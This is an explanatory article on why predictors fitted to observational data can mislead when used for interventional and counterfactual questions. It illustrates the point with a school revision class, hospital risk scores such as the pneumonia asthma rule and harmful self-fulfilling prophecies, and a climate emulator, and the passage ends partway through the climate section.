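# Distribution shift and the limits of interventional reasoning with trained predictors

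## What a predictor learns and what an intervention asks

In statistics and machine learning, a predictor is a model fitted to recorded data to estimate an output from one or more inputs. It might use a patient's age and blood pressure to estimate their risk of dying, or the weather to estimate a household's electricity use. Developers usually check a predictor on examples held back from the fitting. Because these come from the same source as the fitting data, a high score is good evidence that the predictor will do well on further cases from that source, but weak evidence that it will do well on others. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the fitting data came from and the distribution on which people later use the predictor.

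Distributions can shift because populations age or hospitals buy new scanners, and also because people act. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) defines an intervention as a deliberate change to the components or mechanisms of a causal model, and represents distribution shifts in general as interventions. This connection matters because people often use predictors to answer questions about actions, such as whether a patient would live longer on a different drug or what sales would be at a higher price. A model fitted to past records will output a number for these questions, but the number alone doesn't show whether the records could support it.

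### Observing a value and setting it

With enough data, a good predictor of an outcome Y from an input X approximates P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases in the training distribution where X happened to equal x. An interventional question concerns P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution Y would have if someone set X to x, overriding whatever normally determines X. The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

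Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, illustrate the gap between prediction and intervention with an old example. Across European countries, regions with more storks tend to have higher birth rates. A model that estimates the birth rate from the number of storks will do well on such regions, and will return a higher birth rate if a user doubles the number of storks in its input. That figure is a sensible estimate for another region that happens to have twice as many storks, but it is no evidence that importing storks would raise the birth rate.

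Stating exactly what an intervention changes requires a little more than probabilities. A structural causal model lists the variables in a system and gives each one a function, called its mechanism, that determines its value from its direct causes and some background variation. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) follows Pearl in modeling do(X = x) as replacing X's mechanism with the constant x, while leaving every other mechanism and the distribution of the background variation unchanged. Conditioning on X = x instead keeps all the mechanisms and discards the cases in which X took another value, and the remaining cases may be unusual in other respects too.

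The smallest example has a hidden variable U, which equals 1 with probability p, and two visible variables, X and Y, that both copy it. Observing X = 1 makes it certain that Y = 1, but forcing X to 1 does not affect Y, which still equals 1 with probability p. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a formal proof that these two probabilities differ for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

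The distinction matters to people who design AI systems around prediction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires developers to train the proposed predictor on questions, written in do notation, about the consequences of its own outputs. The stated reason is that conditioning updates beliefs but does not change the world.

### A revision class

Suppose a school offers a revision class before an exam. Half of the students are well prepared (Z = 1) and half are not (Z = 0). Attendance (X) matches preparation 90 per cent of the time: nine in ten of the well-prepared students attend, and nine in ten of the others stay away. The chance of passing is

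0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5Z.

So the class helps a little and preparation helps a lot. Out of 1,000 students, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Well prepared | Attended | Students | Chance of passing | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 450 | 0.2 | 90 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 0.8 | 360 |

Of the 500 students who attended, 375 passed, a rate of 0.75. Of the 500 who did not, 125 passed, a rate of 0.25. With enough data, a predictor whose only input is attendance will output these two rates. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 75 per cent of the students it gives a 75 per cent chance of passing do pass. It is suitable for predicting who will pass in a year when students decide whether to attend as they did before.

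Suppose the head teacher wants to know what would happen if everyone had to attend. Half the students would be well prepared, as before, so the pass rate would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. If the school cancelled the class, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. The effect of the class is the difference, 0.10, which is a fifth of the 0.50 gap between attenders and non-attenders. Compulsory attendance would raise the present pass rate of 0.50 by five percentage points. A head teacher who used the predictor's 0.75 as a forecast for compulsory attendance would expect 200 more passes per thousand students than the policy would produce.

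The figures 0.75 and 0.55 are both averages of the same two numbers, 0.3 and 0.8, the pass rates of unprepared and prepared attenders. They differ in the weights. Among students who chose to attend, nine in ten are prepared; among students whom the school compels to attend, half are. In general, if Z covers every common cause of attendance and passing, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z),

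where the sum runs over the values of Z. This is the backdoor adjustment. The ordinary conditional P(Y | X = x) has P(Z = z | X = x) in place of the last factor. A school that had recorded preparation could thus get the right answer from a predictor with both inputs. The hard part is the condition on Z, the assumption that no common cause is missing, which Stith and colleagues describe as untestable in practice.

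Better calibration would not have helped the head teacher. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes a case where a predictor estimates an outcome from a person's characteristic x, without the treatment as an input, and correctly gives x + 1 on average. This estimate would be correct if past treatment averaged +1 on some scale and each unit raised the outcome by 1, but also if past treatment averaged −1 and each unit lowered the outcome by 1. The predictor is identical and perfectly calibrated in both cases, yet the sensible treatment decisions are opposite.

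### When two inputs always move together

Recording preparation lets the head teacher separate the influence of attendance from that of preparation only because 50 unprepared students attended and 50 prepared students did not. Without these students, X always equals Z, so every prepared student attends and nobody else does. The pass rates are then 0.8 and 0.2.

Suppose an analyst fits a predictor of the form 0.2 + aX + bZ. Any a and b that add up to 0.6 fit the data perfectly. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the class helps a little. If a = 0.6 and b = 0, the class accounts for the entire 0.6, and if a = −0.1 and b = 0.7, it does harm. All of these predictors give the same output for every student in the data and in a test set from the same school, so testing there cannot distinguish them. A fitting procedure will still return one pair. For instance, a procedure that slightly penalizes large squared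 coefficients will return values close to 0.3 and 0.3, because an even split minimizes the penalty.

An analysis of American Medicaid records found a 31 per cent higher risk of a behavioural or emotional disorder diagnosis in children whose mothers had an appendix or gallbladder operation while pregnant. In *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery*, Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked whether the anaesthetic or the surgery was responsible. The records cover nearly 16.8 million deliveries, but no mother had one without the other. To separate the two effects, they had to assume that surgery affects the child only through recorded events such as infection or preterm birth, and that anaesthesia has no influence on those events. They call these assumptions strong and do not claim to have fully overcome the problem.

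### Confounding, missing support and mechanism change

Predictors go wrong on interventional questions for at least three separate reasons, and the remedies differ.

Confounding misled the head teacher in the opening example. Preparation affects both attendance and passing, so the association between them combines its effect with that of the class. In that example, confounding exaggerated a real benefit, but it can also reverse a ranking. Park and Lee describe a clinic whose physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. At one setting of their model, 25 per cent of the patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do, because the oldest patients would not recover on either treatment. Giving everybody treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent, against 20 per cent for treatment 1.

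The clinic's second problem is missing support. The support of a distribution is the set of input combinations that it contains. Even if the clinic had recorded every patient's age, it would have no data on how treatment 0 affects younger patients, because none of them ever received it. Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which requires every treatment to occur sometimes at every value of the other inputs. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that the conditional mean of the outcome is not defined outside the support. Positivity becomes harder to satisfy as the number of inputs grows, but even with just a few variables, a policy that changes only some of several highly correlated inputs can create combinations that never occurred before.

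A predictor will usually output a figure for such a combination anyway, and sometimes the figure is usable. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) contrasts two gaps in a hospital's data. If the hospital never treated tumours of the oropharynx (the middle part of the throat), a model that uses tumour location as an input has no basis for predictions about patients who have them. If the hospital treated only adults, its model may extrapolate well enough to a sixteen-year-old, but only if its assumptions about the influence of age hold below eighteen, which the adult data cannot confirm.

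Mechanism change means that the outcome depends on the inputs in a new way. Suppose compulsory attendance doubles the size of the revision class and the teacher no longer has time for questions. The 0.1 in the formula shrinks, perhaps to zero, and even a predictor with both inputs and the original true coefficients is now wrong. The definition of do(X = 1) leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, but a real policy may change them. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a second hospital adopts a model for predicting sepsis but uses different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings. Investigators reweight the old cases to resemble the new hospital's patients. This helps little because the readings now relate differently to the disease, and the hospital needed to calibrate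 its measurements instead.

These faults can be hard to tell apart. Butler and colleagues point out that a change in P(Y | X) may come from an altered mechanism, a shift in a hidden common cause or the way cases enter the data, and that all three produce the same statistical pattern. In the school example, the pass rate among attenders falls from 0.75 to 0.55 when attendance becomes compulsory. The class is as good as before, but the mix of students in it has changed. An inspector with only attendance figures might well conclude that the teaching had got worse.

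Statistical diagnosis can partly explain a drop in a predictor's accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It is 70 per cent accurate in West Virginia, where it was fitted, and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. The paper's method divides such a drop into parts due to hard cases becoming more frequent, a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and inputs that were rare or absent in training. The method can measure a changed relation only over inputs that both places share, and it does not identify the cause of the change.

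### When a shift does no harm

Many distribution shifts cause no error. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but the outcome depends on the inputs as before. If a predictor has learned the true conditional distribution of the outcome given the inputs, its predictions remain correct as long as the new inputs fall within the support of the training distribution.

Compulsory attendance moves 450 unprepared students and 50 prepared ones into the room, leaving no one in the table's rows for absent students. For the predictor fitted to the original 1,000 students with both attendance and preparation as inputs, the outputs for the two remaining rows, 0.3 and 0.8, are still correct. Their average over the students is 0.55, the answer the head teacher needed. The intervention is a harmless covariate shift for this predictor but causes large error in the one that uses attendance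 alone.

Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model, chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, if the family of models contains the true conditional distribution of outcomes given inputs, then under some regularity conditions maximum likelihood on the unadjusted training data does as well on the new distribution as any method could, up to a constant factor. If the family doesn't contain the true conditional distribution, this guarantee no longer holds, and giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones can work better.

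In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) predicted smoking status among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, after shifting the age distribution between training and testing. They also found that reweighting helped a simple linear model but harmed a flexible one, which had already captured the relation at both ages. Reweighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the data, such as women in a dataset of men.

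Support in the training data is also a matter of degree. In the original school, 50 unprepared students attended. If attendance had matched preparation 99 per cent of the time, only five would have attended, and the estimate for unprepared attenders would rest on those five. A compulsory class would apply that estimate to 500 students. Ge and colleagues derive an error bound that grows in this situation, when the new distribution depends heavily on quantities about which the training data hold little information.

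Whether a predictor remains reliable under an intervention depends heavily on its inputs, and training accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing them. *Causal Transfer Learning*, by Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example with three blood-cell measurements in mice. A affects Y, and Y affects Z, with less noise in the second link. A developer who wants to predict Y and looks only at accuracy will include Z. If an experimenter then disables a gene that acts directly on both A and Z, P(Y | A) stays the same, but the relation between Y and Z changes, and predictions that rely on Z may be extremely biased. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) makes the general point that spuriously correlated inputs can improve prediction but make a model useless for what-if questions.

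### What randomising achieves

The most direct way to learn about an intervention is to carry it out. Suppose the school tosses a coin for each student and sends only those who get heads to the class. Attendance is then unrelated to preparation, and half of each group is well prepared. The pass rate is 0.55 among students who attend and 0.45 among those who don't, so the effect of the class is 0.10. P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are now equal, so a predictor fitted to the results of the trial can be used to answer the head teacher's question.

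Assigning students by coin flip works even if nobody has measured preparation or thought of it, because the coin is independent of every characteristic the students bring with them. It also solves the problem at the school where X always equalled Z, since it assigns some unprepared students to the class and keeps some prepared ones out.

The trial randomises only attendance, however. Well-prepared students in it will still pass more often than the others, possibly because of something behind their preparation, such as help at home. A trial in which half the school attends also does not show what would happen if the whole school did. As Stith and colleagues explain, the standard analysis assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment of others, and a crowded classroom breaks that assumption. Many interventions are too expensive to try, or wrong to try, as when doctors expect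 a treatment to hurt the patient.

### Why counterfactual questions are harder still

A trial establishes how people fare under each option, but even a perfect trial can fail to answer a counterfactual question, which is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen.

Suppose half of patients recover if they take a drug and half recover if they don't. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm every patient who would otherwise have recovered. Anything in between is also consistent with these recovery rates. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a similar example, an online experiment with a 50% click rate for both versions of a product, and proves that, except in degenerate cases, even unlimited experimental data do not determine the fraction of people a change harms.

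No patient both takes the drug and goes without it, so the trial shows the distribution of outcomes under each option but not how the two outcomes pair up within one person. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) classifies questions that need only the separate distributions as interventional, and those that need the pairing, or the outcomes of a single individual, as counterfactual.

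The revision class shows how much this leaves undecided. Suppose a well-prepared student attended and passed, and we want to know whether she would have passed without the class. Pearl's procedure has three steps: infer her background variation from what happened, change her attendance in the model, and recompute the result. Let luck in the exam be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with a student passing if it is below 0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5Z. Since she passed, her number was below 0.8. Without the class she would have needed a number below 0.7, so the probability that she would have passed anyway is 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. Now suppose that attending gives her a new draw of luck, independent of the one she would have had at home. Her pass is then no evidence about how she would have done without the class, and the probability is 0.7. Both models reproduce every figure in the table and predict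 the same result for any trial the school could run.

Other data can sometimes narrow the possibilities. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a trial in which 10 per cent of patients die with the drug and 10 per cent die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. If patients who chose for themselves all survived, whether or not they took the drug, it could not be inert, because their choices had evidently made a difference.

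Researchers disagree about whether such knowledge should guide treatment. Mueller and Pearl hold that a patient has good reason to care about the chance that a drug will kill someone who would otherwise have lived, which an average does not show. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". A doctor who always picks the option with the higher probability of recovery, given everything on record about the patient, will see the most recoveries. If the aim is to maximise recoveries, that argument is hard to fault, and interventional probabilities are enough. But a court deciding whether a drug caused a death faces a counterfactual question whatever the best treatment policy is.

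### Questions about the world and questions about the model

All of these questions concern students or patients, but people also change a predictor's inputs to learn about the predictor itself. For example, a developer takes one student's record, switches X from 1 to 0, and notes how the output changes. This is also an intervention, but because it is on a computer program, the developer can perform it exactly and without confounding. If the program uses a = 0.6 and b = 0, the output falls by 0.6. That figure is correct for the program but not for the class, whose real effect is 0.1.

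Limited support also causes trouble when a developer probes a program by changing its inputs. If X always equalled Z in the training data, a record with X = 0 and Z = 1 describes a kind of student who never occurred, and the program's output for it may reveal little about how the program treats real students. Suppose one program puts the whole 0.6 on attendance and another puts it all on preparation. They give the same output for every actual student, but a developer who probes them with such records will explain the first program's output by attendance and the second's by preparation.

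Some analysts hope to serve both purposes by treating an input's importance to the model as a measure of its effect in the world. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) derives conditions, including positivity and the absence of hidden confounding, under which one such measure has a causal meaning. It also proposes a warning sign, the share of an input's variance that the other inputs explain. For attendance, that share is 0.64 in the original school and 1 in the school where X always equals Z.

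## Hospital risk scores that reflect past treatment

A hospital risk score estimates a patient's chance of an outcome, such as death, from what doctors know at admission. Developers fit it to the records of past patients, almost all of whom received some treatment, so the score describes how patients fared under the care hospitals gave at the time. Hospitals often want to use the score to change that care, and they then face the same problem as the head teacher with the attendance figures.

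### Asthma and pneumonia

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model for identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment would cost less and be more comfortable for people with mild cases. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11 per cent of whom died, and included 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30 per cent of test patients whom the models rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 per cent died.

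One of the methods produced simple if-then rules. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one rule, learned from one of the project's pneumonia datasets, gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017) added in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

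The rule correctly predicted deaths under existing practice. Caruana (2022) remarks that a model with such patterns is a good one for health insurers, and that predicting these patterns gives it high accuracy on the test set. But the researchers wanted to use predictions to decide whom to send home. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. A good predictor fitted to the hospital records would output 5 per cent. If a doctor sends an asthmatic patient home because of that prediction, the patient loses the intensive care that kept the risk low, and the risk of death rises to 25 per cent.

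The 25 per cent could not have come from the records, because every patient in the database was in hospital. Home treatment lay outside the support of the data, so adding the place of treatment as an input would have changed nothing. Cooper and colleagues recognised this and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. That is plausible for a healthy thirty-year-old with mild pneumonia, but it fails for patients whose risk is low because of hospital treatment. They wrote that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but such a trial would be unethical because it would probably send some severely ill people home.

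Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see that weight and change it. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could also have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, but had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive care, and the network might have learned to rate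 them as safe to send home.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843, and a doctor could inspect every curve. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, which the earlier team had not noticed, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. They propose deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it. This removes an obvious error, but the expert has to choose the size of the new term from medical knowledge, because the records do not contain it. Inspection also works best on patterns that look absurd. If good care had reduced the apparent danger of some condition without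 reversing it, a doctor reading the curves would have had little reason to object.

### How a harmful policy can raise a score's accuracy

The pneumonia team caught the asthma rule before any doctor acted on it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital's routine checks might not reveal that a rule it had adopted was harmful.

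Their deliberately simple setting has one treatment and one yes-or-no feature X that divides patients into two groups. At first the hospital ignores X and treats either everyone or no one. Developers then fit a score f(X), the predicted probability of the outcome, and the hospital starts treating only patients whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls between the two groups' scores, so only one group now gets the treatment. The mix of patients stays the same. The authors call the score harmful if either group does worse than under the old policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. A score that meets both conditions is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

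The paper's clinical example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre that has been giving it to everyone decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and the authors assume that it does nothing for the survival of patients with slow-growing ones. The paper gives the example in symbols, and the numbers below are illustrative.

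| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, score decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |

While the centre treats everyone, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survive. A well-fitted model outputs 0.6 and 0.4, and the centre sets the treatment threshold at 0.5. Patients with slow-growing tumours still receive the treatment, which does not help them live longer, and 300 survive as before. The centre stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, whom the treatment was helping, and their survival falls to 20 per cent. The policy causes 100 more deaths within six months.

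When a model has only two possible outputs, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of patients who died who had the lower one. Under the old policy, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 300 of the 500 patients who died had fast-growing ones. Both shares are 0.6, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, the shares are 300 out of 400 and 400 out of 600, so the AUC is about 0.71. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. The AUC rose because the 100 extra deaths were all among patients with fast-growing tumours, whom the model already ranked lower.

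Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall when the hospital adopts the score, however well or badly the model ranked patients beforehand. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

Successful treatment can lower the AUC in the same way. Suppose a hospital uses a score to predict heart attacks among 1,000 untreated patients, then starts giving a preventive drug to the 500 with the highest scores. Heart attacks in that group fall from 150 to 75, while the other 500 patients still have 50. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the drug has made the two groups' heart attack rates more similar. If the hospital abandoned the score because of its lower AUC, and therefore stopped giving these patients the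 drug, they would have 75 more heart attacks.

In this two-group setting, a change in the AUC shows whether the policy helped, but only if we know which patients the hospital previously treated.

| Treated before | Treated with the score | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
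| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer these rules for judging past deployments and advise against relying on the rules for new scores. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a score is introduced, and the researchers leave such mixed policies to future work, along with features that take more than two values. They do not estimate how many scores in use are harmful, but they describe an existing practice of the same form, in which doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook because they expect treatment to be futile.

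### Calibration before and after deployment

A check of calibration would have picked up the change at the cancer centre, where the model still output 0.4 for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent of them survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove something more general. When a hospital adopts a score, the change in a group's outcome rate equals

(new treatment rate − old treatment rate) × effect of the treatment in that group.

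A model that is calibrated on the old data predicts each group's old outcome rate. If it is still calibrated after deployment, the same prediction must also equal the new rate, so the rate has not changed. Either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the treatment does not affect the predicted outcome in that group. Because outcomes stay the same in both cases, the authors conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

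The proof assumes exact calibration, an unchanged mix of patients and unchanged treatment effects. It also assumes that the score separates the two groups, so that each output is given to only one kind of patient. If two equally common kinds of patient received the same output, and losing the treatment helped one as much as it hurt the other, the model could stay calibrated even though survival changed within each group.

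"Not useful" is also too strong for some purposes, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Cooper and colleagues wanted to send patients home without raising their risk of death. If low-risk patients had done just as well at home, a pneumonia score would have stayed calibrated while saving money and sparing people a hospital stay.

### Monitoring scores in use

Regulators ask hospitals and manufacturers to monitor models after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency concentrates on predictive performance, which cannot by itself show whether a model helps or harms patients. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that American and European authorities do not specify methods for detecting a decline in performance.

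Hospitals usually respond to a badly calibrated score by refitting it on recent patients, which can make matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical score for deciding who gets ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The score gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival, and the hospital does not offer ECMO below 10 per cent. This patient and others like them die without it, and the refitted model then predicts a 0 per cent chance of survival. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital's records cannot show this because none of them receive it.

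*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would weaken the loop, but the refitted model would depend heavily on patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, and those patients may have been healthier than their scores implied.

When a score prompts effective prevention, the distortion is in the opposite direction. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated models whose true accuracy stayed constant while doctors acted on more and more of their alerts. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the observed share of alerts followed by the predicted event was off by about 65 per cent, and the observed share of events preceded by an alert was off by about 40 per cent.

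Their correction adds back the events that treatment prevented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 20 of them have the event. If the hospital estimates that treatment prompted by the alerts prevented 30 more, 50 of the 100 would have had the event without the score, so the alerts are right half the time instead of a fifth. The method recovered the true accuracy in the simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, with no hidden confounding, and it assumes that the score influences doctors only through its alerts. Adding treatment as an input to the predictor does not solve the problem. Ansari and colleagues warn that treatment often raises the predicted risk in such a model, presumably because doctors treat sicker patients, and that this widens the gap between predictions and outcomes.

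This makes published accuracy figures hard to interpret. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, had an AUC of only 0.63 at a large academic centre and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026). The model may have generalised badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC in an evaluation like this one could also result from doctors successfully treating the patients the model flagged, and the AUC alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

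### Predicting outcomes under each treatment

The cancer centre needed to know each patient's chance of survival with and without radiotherapy. These chances are 0.6 and 0.6 for slow-growing tumours, and 0.4 and 0.2 for fast-growing ones. With these figures, the centre would have treated only the patients with fast-growing tumours, which would have halved the number of treatments and still left 500 survivors.

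Researchers call this approach prediction under intervention. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned a version of it that would use records of pneumonia patients treated at home and in hospital to predict outcomes in each setting. Such models require either large randomised trials with detailed information on each patient or observational data without hidden confounding. They also require positivity, which would fail for asthmatic patients if doctors admitted all of them. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that evaluations based on past data can fail catastrophically when a model extrapolates beyond the treatments on record.

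Checking these models is harder than checking an ordinary score because nobody observes how a treated patient would have done untreated. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) follows a procedure from earlier work on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Analysts adjust the survival times of patients who started a statin to estimate how long each would have gone without the event had they not started the drug. They then compute calibration and discrimination in the usual way. The results are only as reliable as the estimate of the statin's effect used in the adjustment.

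### Testing the policy in a trial

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the score as it would test a drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the score to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Cooper and colleagues had suggested a similar trial for pneumonia. At the cancer centre, such a trial would have shown, without anyone having to interpret an AUC, that 40 per cent of patients survived under doctors who followed the score and 50 per cent under the others. Doctors still make the final decision in this design, unlike in a trial that sends patients home at random.

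The comparison includes every step from the prediction to the treatment the patient receives. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the use of a model from the clinician's decision and from the treatment received, since clinicians may modify a recommendation and a planned treatment may never take place. A trial may therefore find no benefit from a good score because doctors ignored it.

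Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time patients and practice may have changed, and that a result from one hospital may not hold at another. Ansari and colleagues note that once doctors rely on a score, withholding it from randomly selected patients raises ethical concerns. This is a good reason to run the trial before the score becomes routine.

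### When ranking patients by risk is enough

Ordinary risk scores can still be useful for treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues themselves say that patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease should benefit more from preventive treatment, such as cholesterol-lowering drugs, than patients at low risk, although doctors expect some benefit for everyone. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk. It lowers a 40 per cent risk by ten percentage points and a 4 per cent risk by one. Ranking patients by risk therefore also ranks them by benefit, so a doctor with a limited supply of the drug can use the score to decide who should get it.

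However, the score must estimate risk without the drug. If many high-risk patients in the records were already taking it, they will look safer than they are, as the asthmatic patients did. The link between risk and benefit also needs separate evidence, and it does not always hold. In Balcarcel and colleagues' ECMO example, treatment may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who is at high risk of death and cannot have a transplant, while a patient at equally high risk after a stem-cell transplant might still benefit.

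Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used data on 14,199 inpatients, the same number as in Cooper and colleagues' database, to derive a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. Doctors call it the Pneumonia Severity Index. Researchers have since studied its use in several countries and found that on the whole it improved care, which the inpatient records alone could not have shown.

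## A climate emulator whose two main inputs had always moved together

Climate scientists can set any input of a simulated atmosphere to any value and run the simulation again. Physics-based climate models are slow, so several groups now train neural networks, known as emulators, to imitate them. When someone uses an emulator to answer an interventional question, the physics-based model can carry out the same intervention and provide a reference answer. The pneumonia researchers had no such reference, because a hospital cannot send severely ill patients home at random to learn what happens to them.

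The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE) comes from the Allen Institute for AI. It starts from a snapshot of temperature, humidity and wind on a one-degree grid with eight vertical layers. It also receives conditions that it does not predict, including sea surface temperature and the global carbon dioxide concentration. From these it predicts the atmosphere six hours later, then starts the next step from that prediction, so a simulated year takes 1,460 steps. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second version simulates about 1,500 years a day and uses about a seven-hundredth of the energy of SHiELD, the physics-based model from an American government laboratory that it imitates.

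The researchers ran SHiELD from 1940 onwards with the observed sea surface temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide, and trained an emulator, ACE2-SHiELD, on the output. They held out 2001 to 2010 for testing. Over that decade, the emulator's errors in average surface conditions were typically 1.1 to 1.5 times as large as the differences between two runs of SHiELD, so by the usual standard of held-out accuracy it had little room to improve.

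### Why one record cannot separate two trends

Since 1940, carbon dioxide concentrations have risen and the sea surface has warmed, largely because the extra gas traps heat that the ocean slowly absorbs. The emulator receives the two only as inputs that trend upward together, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues point out that the causal link between them may be hard to learn from changes over six hours.

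The two inputs affect the air differently. Sea surface temperature largely determines the average temperature of the air near the ground. At a given sea surface temperature, carbon dioxide has little effect there, but it cools the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up.

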